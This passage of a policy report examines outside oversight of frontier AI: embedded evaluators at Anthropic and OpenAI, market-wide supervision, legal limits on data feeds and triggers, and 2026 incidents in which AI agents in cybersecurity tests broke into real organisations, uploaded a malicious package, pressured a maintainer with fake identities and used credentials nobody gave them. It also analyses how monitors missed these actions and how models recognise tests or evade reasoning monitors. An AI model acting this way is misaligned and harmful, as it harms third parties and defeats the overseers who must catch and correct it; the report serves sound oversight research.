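- Alignment. METR would analyse the developer's internal incidents, and whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. If a developer trains a model until the visible misconduct stops, the model may have improved or may only have become harder to catch.
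- Control. Here METR would ask whether agents working inside the company could do serious harm without anyone catching them.
- AI research. METR would estimate how much automation is speeding up the growth of AI capabilities inside the company.

The first two subjects require much more access than a conversation with the finished model. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes one example, OpenAI's agreement with METR. METR will assess misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. It can sample snapshots of the model saved at different points in the run, transcripts of what the model did in training and testing, and the records of OpenAI's own misalignment monitors. METR could use the snapshots to find out when a misaligned behaviour appeared, and the transcripts may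 show failures that the monitors missed.

METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations. AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens to run them. METR therefore still depends partly on these companies, since it can run only as many tests as its token allowance covers, and a company could reduce the next allowance. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest.

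### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes how they would observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and talk to staff. They could use this access to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, look for blind spots and report incidents.

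Within weeks, on October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive this access and would publish its risk assessments. The team has six members, and Anthropic gave them equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face.

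The right to publish has become stronger. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that would have let Anthropic veto the whole review, though Anthropic made no redactions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions under the new arrangement. It can still remove confidential information.

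METR's heavily redacted November assessment of AI research at Anthropic was an early test of these terms. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions. Anthropic said it redacted the evidence to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

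The reason for the redactions is plausible, because rivals would value a detailed account of how a leading company speeds up its research. But METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers have to trust METR's choice among them, which is the reliance on private judgement that Cotra objects to. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could read the full version without passing it to competitors. A second evaluator could too, and might interpret the evidence differently.

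OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, answered Anthropic's commitment on September 12 by pledging embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for a first phase. Each gets internal access based on what its evaluation needs, which can include source code, training data and discussions with researchers. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge, and notes that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable.

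Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training gave models a reason to subvert their developers' intentions, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for redactions just because a finding is unfavourable.

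Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell its evaluators unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over testimony about its own failures. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a weekend, for example, access to the monitor's records would matter a great deal, because Apollo could use them to check the claim itself.

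Goodfire will study the internal workings of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but a regulator shouldn't count it as an audit.

OpenAI says the agreements fulfill its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, which also signed, says companies pledged in the Accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. Amodei says it advocates industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's own. A pledge to "partner" can cover anything from giving six people desks and logins to allowing a few weeks of testing from outside, so two signatories can both say they have kept it while offering very different access.

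Embedded evaluators may hear about a problem on the day it happens, but their reports take much longer, so their work doesn't yet amount to a real-time audit. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR published its assessment of the month to March 16 nine weeks later, on May 19. An evaluator could work faster with a live copy of the monitors' alerts and permission to call a regulator directly.

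The company also decides whom to invite and can end a voluntary arrangement. Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants work for the regulator, and the plants cannot dismiss them. California's AB 1 would move AI evaluators closer to that model by having the state assign them.

### A regulator that watches the whole market

None of these evaluators would notice a problem that is visible only in data from many companies. Suppose 30 banks use customer-service agents built on the same model, and an update makes the model refund charges slightly too often. Each bank sees a few odd refunds and blames its own settings. A supervisor who receives refund counts from all 30 can see that the change began at every bank on the same day.

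This is the main argument for the "Agentic Supervisory Model" that Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, recommends to Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers. The FCA's board commissioned the review to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. The review expects many firms to hand much more work to AI, and their staff to move from doing tasks to approving them and eventually to observing. If many firms rely on similar models, data and suppliers, their systems may fail together or make the same move at once.

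Customers' own agents could add to this by moving savings to whichever bank offers the best rate. The review's research found that one in five British adults is already open to letting AI make financial decisions for them. If enough people used such agents, money could flow between banks continuously, and a supervisor who waits for quarterly figures would face the problem American regulators had with Silicon Valley Bank.

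Mills therefore wants the FCA to monitor the whole system, including shared models and infrastructure, in addition to supervising individual firms. AI tools would look for patterns across firms and emerging harms that no firm can see alone, and human supervisors would remain in charge. To catch a problem while transactions are still in progress, the tools would need to exchange data with firms' systems in near real time. A few standard measurements, such as refunds per thousand customers, would probably be enough for a first version.

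The review doesn't bind the FCA, whose board and executive decide which recommendations to take forward. The firms that responded mostly wanted to know how existing rules apply to AI, and didn't ask for a new system. Mills agrees that the overall framework is sound and warns against rushing to write rules.

The most obvious risk is relying on AI to check AI. If the FCA's software runs on the same model as the banks' agents, a flaw in that model could cause the bad refunds and also keep the software from detecting them. Using a different supplier's model would help only somewhat, since models from different families still make many of the same mistakes. Simple counts and comparisons don't have this weakness, so the FCA could use them to flag possible problems and use AI to help investigate.

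About 26% of people trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, and these tools may fall outside the FCA's remit. Even a feed from every bank would show the supervisor only the resulting transfers, not the advice behind them. Firms might also become less careful if they believed the regulator was monitoring on their behalf. After a failure, they might argue that the FCA had the data and did nothing.

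The US government has so far concentrated on testing. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). These tests give officials an independent view of what a model can do, but they don't track what copies of the model are doing a month later.

### Money is easier to find than people

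The cost of embedded evaluators is small for the largest developers. If each member of a six-person team costs $500,000 a year, including equipment and security, the team costs $3 million a year. That is 0.3% of the $1 billion in annual research spending at which SB 27's limits would begin.

The published figures are for building up the whole field. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year. In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of its lines of work in 2026, one of which included regular risk assessments of companies. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

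Accenture's involvement shows how money on this scale can complicate independence. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it benefits commercially when they trust the models. Its tests may still be sound, and its knowledge of how businesses use AI is useful, but this commercial interest is a good reason to have someone else repeat some of the tests. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and no standard for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

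Experts are harder to find. A statement quoted in *The situation we are in* describes METR and other independent organisations as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. They struggle to build tests fast enough, answer developers' safety claims and carry out all the assessments that companies and governments request. METR works with Anthropic and OpenAI, partners with Britain's AI Security Institute and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office, so if it overlooks a kind of failure, several companies and governments may overlook it too.

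The same people also move between the companies and those who check them. *Trust but Verify* had 13 writers, one of whom has since joined Anthropic, while another has joined the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. One of the report's advisers now works at OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, and banning them would shrink an already small field. A waiting period before an evaluator can join a company it has just assessed would be a reasonable compromise, if the evaluator's employer can afford it.

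### Too many logs, and thieves who want them

A complete record of what agents do is too large for people to read. If the purchasing agent takes 2,000 steps a day and each log entry fills 50 kilobytes, it produces 100 megabytes of logs a day. A million such agents would produce 100 terabytes a day. If each agent instead sent the regulator 100 bytes of key figures every minute, they would send 144 gigabytes a day in total, about 700 times less. Even the Consolidated Audit Trail, which covers only share and options trading, costs over $200 million a year.

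A central store of full logs would also attract thieves because it would hold the secrets of thousands of firms. Evaluators are already targets. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and spent a substantial amount of credit. In May, others systematically probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. An evaluator that holds snapshots of unreleased models would be a much more attractive target.

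Most of the data is safer if it stays where it is. The manufacturer can keep its full log and send the auditor only the hashes, which don't disclose the contents. The auditor would request the original entries only after an alarm or for a random check, and would treat a missing entry as a violation. For unreleased models, evaluators can work on the developer's computers, but they then depend on the developer for access.

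### What a small firm could afford

Cost is the main obstacle for the manufacturer. A week has 168 hours, so having one person on watch at all times takes at least five employees, allowing for holidays and illness. At €60,000 each, they would cost €300,000 a year, which is probably more than the purchasing agent saves. If an outside auditor's team of five watched 50 such firms, the staff would cost each firm €6,000 a year, as long as alarms were rare enough for one person to handle.

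The vendor that built the agent could spread the cost further by having the shared software audited once for all its customers. Each manufacturer would then need checks only on its own spending limits, approvals and supplier list. A regulator could also exempt agents that the bank blocks from spending more than, say, €1,000 a day, so the manufacturer would not need anyone on watch at night.

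## How well does live monitoring catch misbehaving AI agents?

During 2026, AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' systems while taking cybersecurity tests. As far as the published accounts show, none of the developers detected the break-ins while they were happening. They found out days or months later from a testing partner, a search of old records or an alarm about something else.

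### Who noticed, and when

In most of these tests, the agent had to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Developers switch off some safeguards for such tests to measure everything the model can do. The security firm Irregular ran several tests on networks that were supposed to be closed, but a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, allowed internet access on purpose.

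| Case | When it happened | First detection | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI had an alert on 19 July and made the connection on 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July |
| Anthropic, three incidents | From April | Anthropic, 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, in August | September |
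| Google, three incidents | May | No time given for Google; Irregular told the developers in late July | 18 September |
| OpenAI, in Irregular's test | No date given | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | 5 August |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | 4 August |

The Hugging Face attack is the best-documented case. OpenAI's technical report on it lists several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on a shared server and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had brought the server down, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and restarted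 the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

The agents got into Hugging Face's live systems on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running code on one machine to having administrator access across several clusters of machines. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned activity inside its own network, and the company found the link to Hugging Face a day later, when the two companies compared stolen credentials. By then Hugging Face had contained the attack, Fortune (2026) reported. The agents had also been able to read 956 secrets stored at OpenAI, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

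Anthropic started looking for incidents only because of OpenAI's disclosure. Its search of 141,006 test runs began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two victims that Anthropic was able to reach had noticed nothing. One automatic check did work at the time. After an agent uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, PyPI's own security systems removed it in about an hour, but 15 systems had already run it.

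The search also missed a set of records. Anthropic came across them in August and found a fourth incident, from January. Its September assessment describes a much wider search of 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents, which involved seven runs in all, and nothing else as serious. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months because nobody had looked at the records that contained it, so a more accurate monitor would not have helped.

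Google and Meta have published less. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google confirmed its three incidents after a newspaper revealed them, about seven weeks after Irregular told the developers. The article gives no date for any detection by Google itself. Meta blamed an error by its testing partner, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). OpenAI (2026) gave no date for its incident in Irregular's test.

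AISI was the quickest to catch misbehaving agents. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and staff shut down every run within an hour. But the activity had gone on for up to three days, and AISI had no monitor for watching the test live.

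Stopping the agents was fast once somebody looked. AISI took an hour, and Anthropic halted its tests on the day its review began. Nearly all the delay came before anyone looked. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, so even a check every few hours could have interrupted them.

Incident reports like these are the only evidence here of how monitoring performs in organisations' everyday work. They can't show how often agents misbehave unnoticed, because they include only cases that somebody found and chose to publish.

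### Which triggers would have fired?

No regulatory trigger applied to these tests. The entries below are inferences from the published timelines about when each kind would have fired.

| Trigger | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Irregular's tests | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before the test, with no information about behaviour | Same | Same |
| Score on a capability test | Too late, because the harm happened during the test | Same | Same |
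| Internet connection from a closed test | 26 May, and again on 8 July | At the first outside connection | Never, because AISI allowed access |
| Agent uses a credential nobody gave it | 13 May | During several of the break-ins | In some runs |
| 500 steps without approval | Unclear | In time for two of Anthropic's three main incidents | Unclear |
| Serious incident in the same organisation | 5 July at the latest | Not before the discoveries in July | 28 July |
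| Serious incident elsewhere | Not in time | 21 July, after the harm | 21 July, four days before the test |

The connection trigger looks like the most worthwhile one for closed tests because it needs no judgement about what an agent intends. It should also rarely give false alarms, since a closed test has no reason to contact the outside world. Anthropic says that checking every internet path beforehand could have helped. AISI's test would have needed a more detailed rule, for example one that listed the sites from which agents could download tools and banned them from creating accounts anywhere else.

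A step limit would have had mixed results. Claude Opus 4.7 did not find the real company it attacked until step 1,816, and Anthropic's internal research model did not turn to machines outside its task until step 764. A pause at step 500 would have come before both. It would have come too late for Claude Mythos 5, whose conduct worries Anthropic most and which had committed to its plan to publish a malicious package by step 67.

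By 5 July, OpenAI had confirmed that agents had taken over a server, which is a reasonable threshold for any incident trigger. An automatic 72-hour suspension would have lasted until the evening of 8 July, only about a day longer than the pause OpenAI chose. A longer pause alone would have changed little, because agents reached the internet again within a day or so of the restart, through a flaw that OpenAI did not know about. A condition for restarting might have done more, such as requiring someone outside the team to demonstrate that agents could not get online.

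The trigger based on incidents elsewhere has in effect been tried. Anthropic voluntarily reviewed its tests after reading OpenAI's disclosure and found three break-ins in a day. AISI began its test four days after the same disclosure, with open internet access and no live monitor for the test. A rule requiring organisations to recheck similar tests after a serious incident would have applied to both. Such a rule would not protect the first victim, and it depends on prompt publication. If Google's incidents in May had come to light at the time, the warning would have arrived before Hugging Face needed it.

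Task difficulty was another early sign of misbehavior. OpenAI's test included 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. AISI also suspects that very hard or badly specified tasks pushed its agents towards unsanctioned methods. An operator with limited staff could watch runs on such tasks first.

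OpenAI has since adopted something close to a trigger of its own. Its monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, by contrast, the responders let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. A pause under the new procedure would come much sooner than any legal deadline for reporting an incident. But OpenAI, not an outside authority, decides what counts as serious and when work resumes.

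### How much did the monitors catch?

Anthropic also tested whether monitors it uses elsewhere would have caught its three main incidents. It ran each monitor on the incident records and measured the share of the agent's actions or turns that it flagged.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, which block hacking | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
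| Auto mode, which checks an action before it runs | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor, which reads records afterwards | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Flagged; share not given |

Catching only a small share of harmful actions is a bigger problem for blocking than for detection. One flag can be enough to alert a person, but a blocking monitor has to stop the specific action that does the damage. If each action had an independent 7% chance of being blocked, an agent would get ten in a row through about half the time. At 66%, it would succeed about once in 50,000 attempts. Real actions aren't independent, because a blocked agent may give up or try something similar, so these figures only roughly indicate the size of the gap.

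Access to a model's written reasoning hindered the offline monitor in one incident and helped it in the other. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only instructions, actions and results. It flagged the internal research model only because that model had noticed the harm and written about it. An operator that ran the monitor only with the reasoning, or only without it, would have missed one of the two incidents. Running both versions and responding to a flag from either would have caught both incidents but raised more false alarms.

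Anthropic's comparison doesn't include false alarm rates, so the number of additional false alarms is unknown. This is a serious omission, because when harm is rare, whether a monitor is worth having depends largely on its false alarm rate. The only hint of these rates is that Anthropic doesn't use the cyber classifiers or auto mode during hacking tests, because they flag too much.

Both companies say their newer monitors would have done better. Anthropic reports that its live blocking monitors catch these behaviours reliably. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the monitors among the changes the company made after the incidents. OpenAI says its current monitoring of written reasoning would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's automatic reviewer also flagged most of the dangerous actions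 in each run it tested. These claims are plausible, but the companies already knew what had happened when they ran the comparisons. A fairer test would use the next incident, or one kept secret from the monitor's developers.

In laboratory tests, researchers plant the misconduct, so they know which runs contain it and can calculate how often a monitor misses it and how often it raises a false alarm. The studies behind TRAC and the false alarm figures in earlier sections did this. In METR's pilot study of four AI companies, monitors caught over 80% of cases in artificial scenarios, according to a summary by URIBurner (2026). However, these tests cover only the scenarios that researchers think to invent. Before its incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real.

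Monitoring also requires an effective response, and warning the agent may not be enough. Anthropic replayed key moments of the Opus 4.7 incident many times, and the model acted against the real company in about 69% of the unaltered replays. When researchers added a notice to the company's system that access was not permitted, the share fell to 23%. An explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. But in AISI's October follow-up, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its rate of attack. An automatic response should therefore cut off the agent's access before explaining why.

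### When a model recognises the test

Triggers based on test scores rely on a model behaving in tests much as it does in use, an assumption that is getting weaker. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes passages from OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document that accompanies a new model. They report more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI says the model scored about the same as its predecessor on most alignment tests, but the same score is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model recognises more of the tests.

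An example with invented numbers shows how this could stop a trigger from firing. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the runs it treats as real and in 1% of those it identifies as tests. If it identifies half of the tests, its measured rate is 5.5%, and a trigger set at 5% fires. If the next version has the same two rates but identifies 90% of the tests, the measured rate drops to 1.9%. The trigger would not fire, and the regulator would record an improvement even though the model's behaviour in real use had not changed.

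The opposite mistake, treating real systems as part of a test, was at least as important in the summer's incidents. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it attacked real computers. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that an agent in AISI's test reasoned that GitHub, which hosted the software project, was probably real, but seems to have concluded that the developers there were part of the exercise. If a model behaves worse when it suspects a test, its test score will overstate the danger in ordinary use. The score is still a useful warning, because the model may mistake ordinary use for a test.

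Anthropic's later simulations show how hard such scores are to interpret. It gave its models a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had said, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. The software running the exercise was also set up to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are probably higher than an ordinary test would give. Anthropic is confident that the newer models are better but doesn't claim to know how often any of them would take such actions in real use.

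AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often in its replays but said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement could come from recognising tests. Asking the model directly does not reliably show whether this is so, because answers can depend on who the model thinks will see them. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

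A bad test result should be enough for a regulator to restrict a model, because it shows that the model can behave that way. Before lifting a restriction, the regulator needs more than a good test result. It also needs records of what agents did in real work, where there is no test to recognise, although a model may still wrongly believe it is being tested.

### What METR could and could not confirm

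An outside reviewer can examine whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions about risk, a question that laboratory tests and incident reports leave open. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", but noted that the evidence might still support "very low". METR's review of that claim, by Jurkovic and colleagues, appeared on 20 October.

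METR's evidence came largely from Anthropic. For a March review of an earlier report, METR (2026) combined unpublished material from the company with public documents and its own measurements of the model's abilities. In October it again had access to unpublished material, including examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is probably the review's most useful finding for anyone designing an audit, because someone who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view.

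METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

The summer's incidents support that doubt. Anthropic's report described the situation up to 15 July, nine days before the company discovered that its models had been breaking into real systems. Anthropic has since acknowledged that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. Coverage was also a problem inside the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists lapses that Anthropic admits in its report, including a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

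Anthropic can fairly reply that none of this amounts to a catastrophe. In its four incidents, each agent worked alone on its assigned task and did not try to conceal its actions. METR accepted the overall rating, but that is the judgement of a small group of experts, and nobody can calculate its error rate as they could for a monitor tested on planted cases. More outside evidence should follow, because Anthropic has agreed to give METR access to staff and to records from beyond the period of the incidents.

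If the risk is low mainly because the models are not capable enough, as METR reasons, its rating applies to July's models and is little evidence about their successors. Anthropic could not extend the rating to a more capable model merely by showing that its monitors had raised no alarms. A new model's first internal use would be a sensible trigger for another review, before the model gets the same access as the old one.

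## What legal limits would these tools meet?

Courts restrict live data feeds because they collect private records, triggers because they can leave an important decision to a formula or an official, and suspensions because they deprive a company of something it owns or depends on. No court has ruled on a complete system of triggers and real-time audits for AI, because none exists. The closest precedents concern hotels, lorries, mines and horse racing.

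### May a regulator demand a continuous feed?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, and it protects a company's records as well as a person's home. Officials usually need a warrant, but courts make an exception for "closely regulated" industries, which firms enter knowing that they will be inspected. In New York v. Burger (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a warrantless inspection of a junkyard and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, and the inspections must be necessary to make the regulation work. The law must also provide an adequate substitute for a warrant, which means it must give owners notice of what inspectors may examine and limit the inspectors' discretion.

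Few industries qualify as closely regulated. Before Los Angeles v. Patel (2015), the Supreme Court had accepted only four (liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards). In Patel, it declined to add hotels and struck down a law that made them show their guest registers to the police on demand. Businesses in other industries must have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, before they face a penalty for refusing an inspection, even though most will never use it.

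A 2018 New York City law resembled the kind of data feed an AI regulator might want. It would have required Airbnb and its competitor HomeAway to send the city a monthly report on every short-term rental, with the address, the host's name and contact details, the number of nights and the money paid. In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.* (Engelmayer, 2019), a federal judge blocked the law before it took effect. The judge praised its precision, which left officials no discretion, but called the scale of the demand "breathtaking". Had the law applied in 2016, it would have covered more than 700,000 Airbnb bookings, whether or not anyone suspected the hosts of breaking the law, and it had no end date. The city had previously issued only 15 targeted subpoenas to the two companies, so it had little evidence that targeted requests didn't work.

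Fortune's *Airbnb Wins Preliminary Ruling Blocking NYC Demand for Data* (2019) reported that the companies also had nowhere to challenge the demand as unreasonable before each monthly deadline. According to EPIC's *Federal Court* (2019), the judge added that before electronic storage, nobody would have thought to make a whole industry copy its customer records every month. The ruling was preliminary, and in 2020 the city and Airbnb settled on quarterly reports that left out some rentals.

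Lorry drivers lost a similar case, *Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association v. Department of Transportation* (Hamilton, 2016). Congress had ordered electronic devices to record driving hours because drivers could easily falsify paper logs. The appeals court held that trucking is closely regulated because of its history of regulation, the breadth of the rules and the danger of the work. Federal limits on driving hours dated back to 1935. The Supreme Court declined to hear the drivers' appeal in June 2017, which made the ruling final (Holland & Knight, 2017).

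| | New York's home-sharing law | Truckers' electronic logs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Nearly everything the platforms recorded about each rental | Time, mileage, engine hours, identity and location to within about a mile |
| Who kept the records | The city received a copy | Drivers and their employers |
| When officials saw them | Every month, in full | During roadside inspections and audits |
| Permitted uses | No restriction | Enforcing the limits on driving hours |
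| Result | Blocked | Upheld |

The drivers had also complained that the devices were not automatic enough, because drivers still had to enter some activities by hand. The judges replied that full automation might require constant video or body sensors, which would be "breathtakingly invasive". So a court that accepts hourly engine readings might still reject a feed of every message an agent sends.

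After the break-ins of 2026, an AI regulator could make a good case that the industry is dangerous. It would have a weaker case that regulation of the industry is long-standing and extensive, because California's reporting law for frontier models took effect only in January 2026. Courts will probably not treat AI developers as closely regulated for some years, and they are even less likely to treat a manufacturer that way if it merely uses a purchasing agent.

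A regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by asking for less data. In 1974 the Supreme Court upheld a rule that banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so automatic reporting above a threshold is not unconstitutional in itself. The manufacturer could keep the full log, as it might for security anyway, and send only daily spending and alarms. To see more, the regulator would need a subpoena, which the manufacturer could contest. Hamilton treated the search as taking place when officials read the data, not when the device stores them, which favours this design. Contesting a subpoena takes time, but Patel leaves an exception for emergencies, so the regulator would not have to wait for a judge while an agent was attacking someone.

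A lawsuit over the Consolidated Audit Trail, the American database of share and options trades, may eventually provide a closer precedent, because the database collects investors' records without suspicion of wrongdoing. Law360's *Davidson et al v. Atkins et al* describes a class action filed in Texas in April 2024, in which the plaintiffs accuse the SEC of illegally collecting the private information of millions of Americans. In June 2025 the SEC asked for a pause because changes to the database might make the case pointless. By January 2026 the conservative think tank leading the suit was opposing further delay, Law360 reported. The plaintiffs' lawyers said on their podcast, *Unwritten Law*, that the case had been on hold for about seven months. They argue that an agency shouldn't be able to postpone a ruling by considering reform while it continues to collect the data.

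The SEC has since considered taking direct control of the database, which the exchanges now run, according to *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* (Doherty, 2026). Law360's *SEC's Atkins Floats Takeover Of Key Market Surveillance Tool* attributes the idea to a letter from the SEC's chairman. Direct control could settle the dispute over which firms pay, but it would make the search question harder to avoid, because the government would hold the records.

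European law focuses on whether the authority needs the data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a Latvian tax authority's demand for monthly data on people advertising cars on a website. The court allowed such demands in principle, provided that the data were necessary for a specific purpose and that the authority collected them for no longer than strictly necessary. A permanent feed from every AI agent would be hard to justify under that test, but one limited to agents above a spending threshold and reviewed each year would have a much better chance.

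### Can a rule change its own numbers?

A threshold determines who has to obey a rule. Critics argue that if an official or a formula can move it, no elected official has chosen who must obey. American courts call this the problem of delegation, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to make laws.

Courts have accepted conditional laws for more than two centuries. In J.W. Hampton v. United States (1928), an importer challenged a tariff law that let the president raise or lower a duty by up to half to match the difference between American and foreign production costs. The president had raised the duty on a chemical, barium dioxide, from four to six cents a pound. The Supreme Court upheld the law because Congress had given the president an "intelligible principle" to apply. An AI law that raised its compute threshold each year to keep pace with the cost of training would easily meet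 this standard. A law that told an agency to restrict "dangerous AI" without further guidance would be more vulnerable to challenge, though the Supreme Court has not struck down a delegation to the executive branch since 1935.

The Supreme Court confirmed this lenient approach in FCC v. Consumers' Research (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telephone companies a fee that pays for service in poor and rural areas, and it recalculates the fee every quarter using forecasts from a private company. The Court accepted both the changing fee and the company's role by six votes to three, because Congress had set limits and the FCC kept the final say. By the same reasoning, an organisation such as METR could calculate whether AI research has accelerated past a threshold, but a public authority would have to adopt the finding before anyone's duties changed.

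Agencies have less freedom when a statute is vague. Until 2024, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Hamilton relied on that practice to accept the trucking agency's definition of "harassment", which covered only pressure that led to unsafe or illegal driving. In Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. If Congress regulated "highly autonomous" agents without defining the term, a court could reject the agency's definition years after companies had built their systems around it. Congress can avoid this by expressly authorizing the agency to define the term and set the threshold. The courts would then check only that the agency stayed within that authority and had good reasons.

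California's supreme court upheld a self-adjusting rule in Kugler v. Yocum (1968). Voters in the city of Alhambra had proposed paying their firefighters at least the average of what the city and county of Los Angeles paid. The court rejected the objection that this would let other governments set Alhambra's wages, partly because Los Angeles had to pay those wages too and had no reason to inflate them. The case suggests that a number from people with their own reasons to keep it honest is a sounder basis for an AI threshold than one produced by the regulated company.

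In the EU, the Commission may use delegated acts to change only the "non-essential elements" of a law. The Court of Justice ruled in 2012, in a case about sea border patrols, that only the legislature may make political choices or authorize serious interference with basic rights. The Commission can update the AI Act's compute threshold because the Act provides for it, but it could not use a delegated act to add an automatic duty to shut models down.

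The same court was more permissive in 2014, when Britain challenged an EU agency's emergency power to ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall). The court upheld the power because the law specified the conditions for using it, and each ban would lapse after three months unless renewed. A power to suspend AI agents could follow this model closely.

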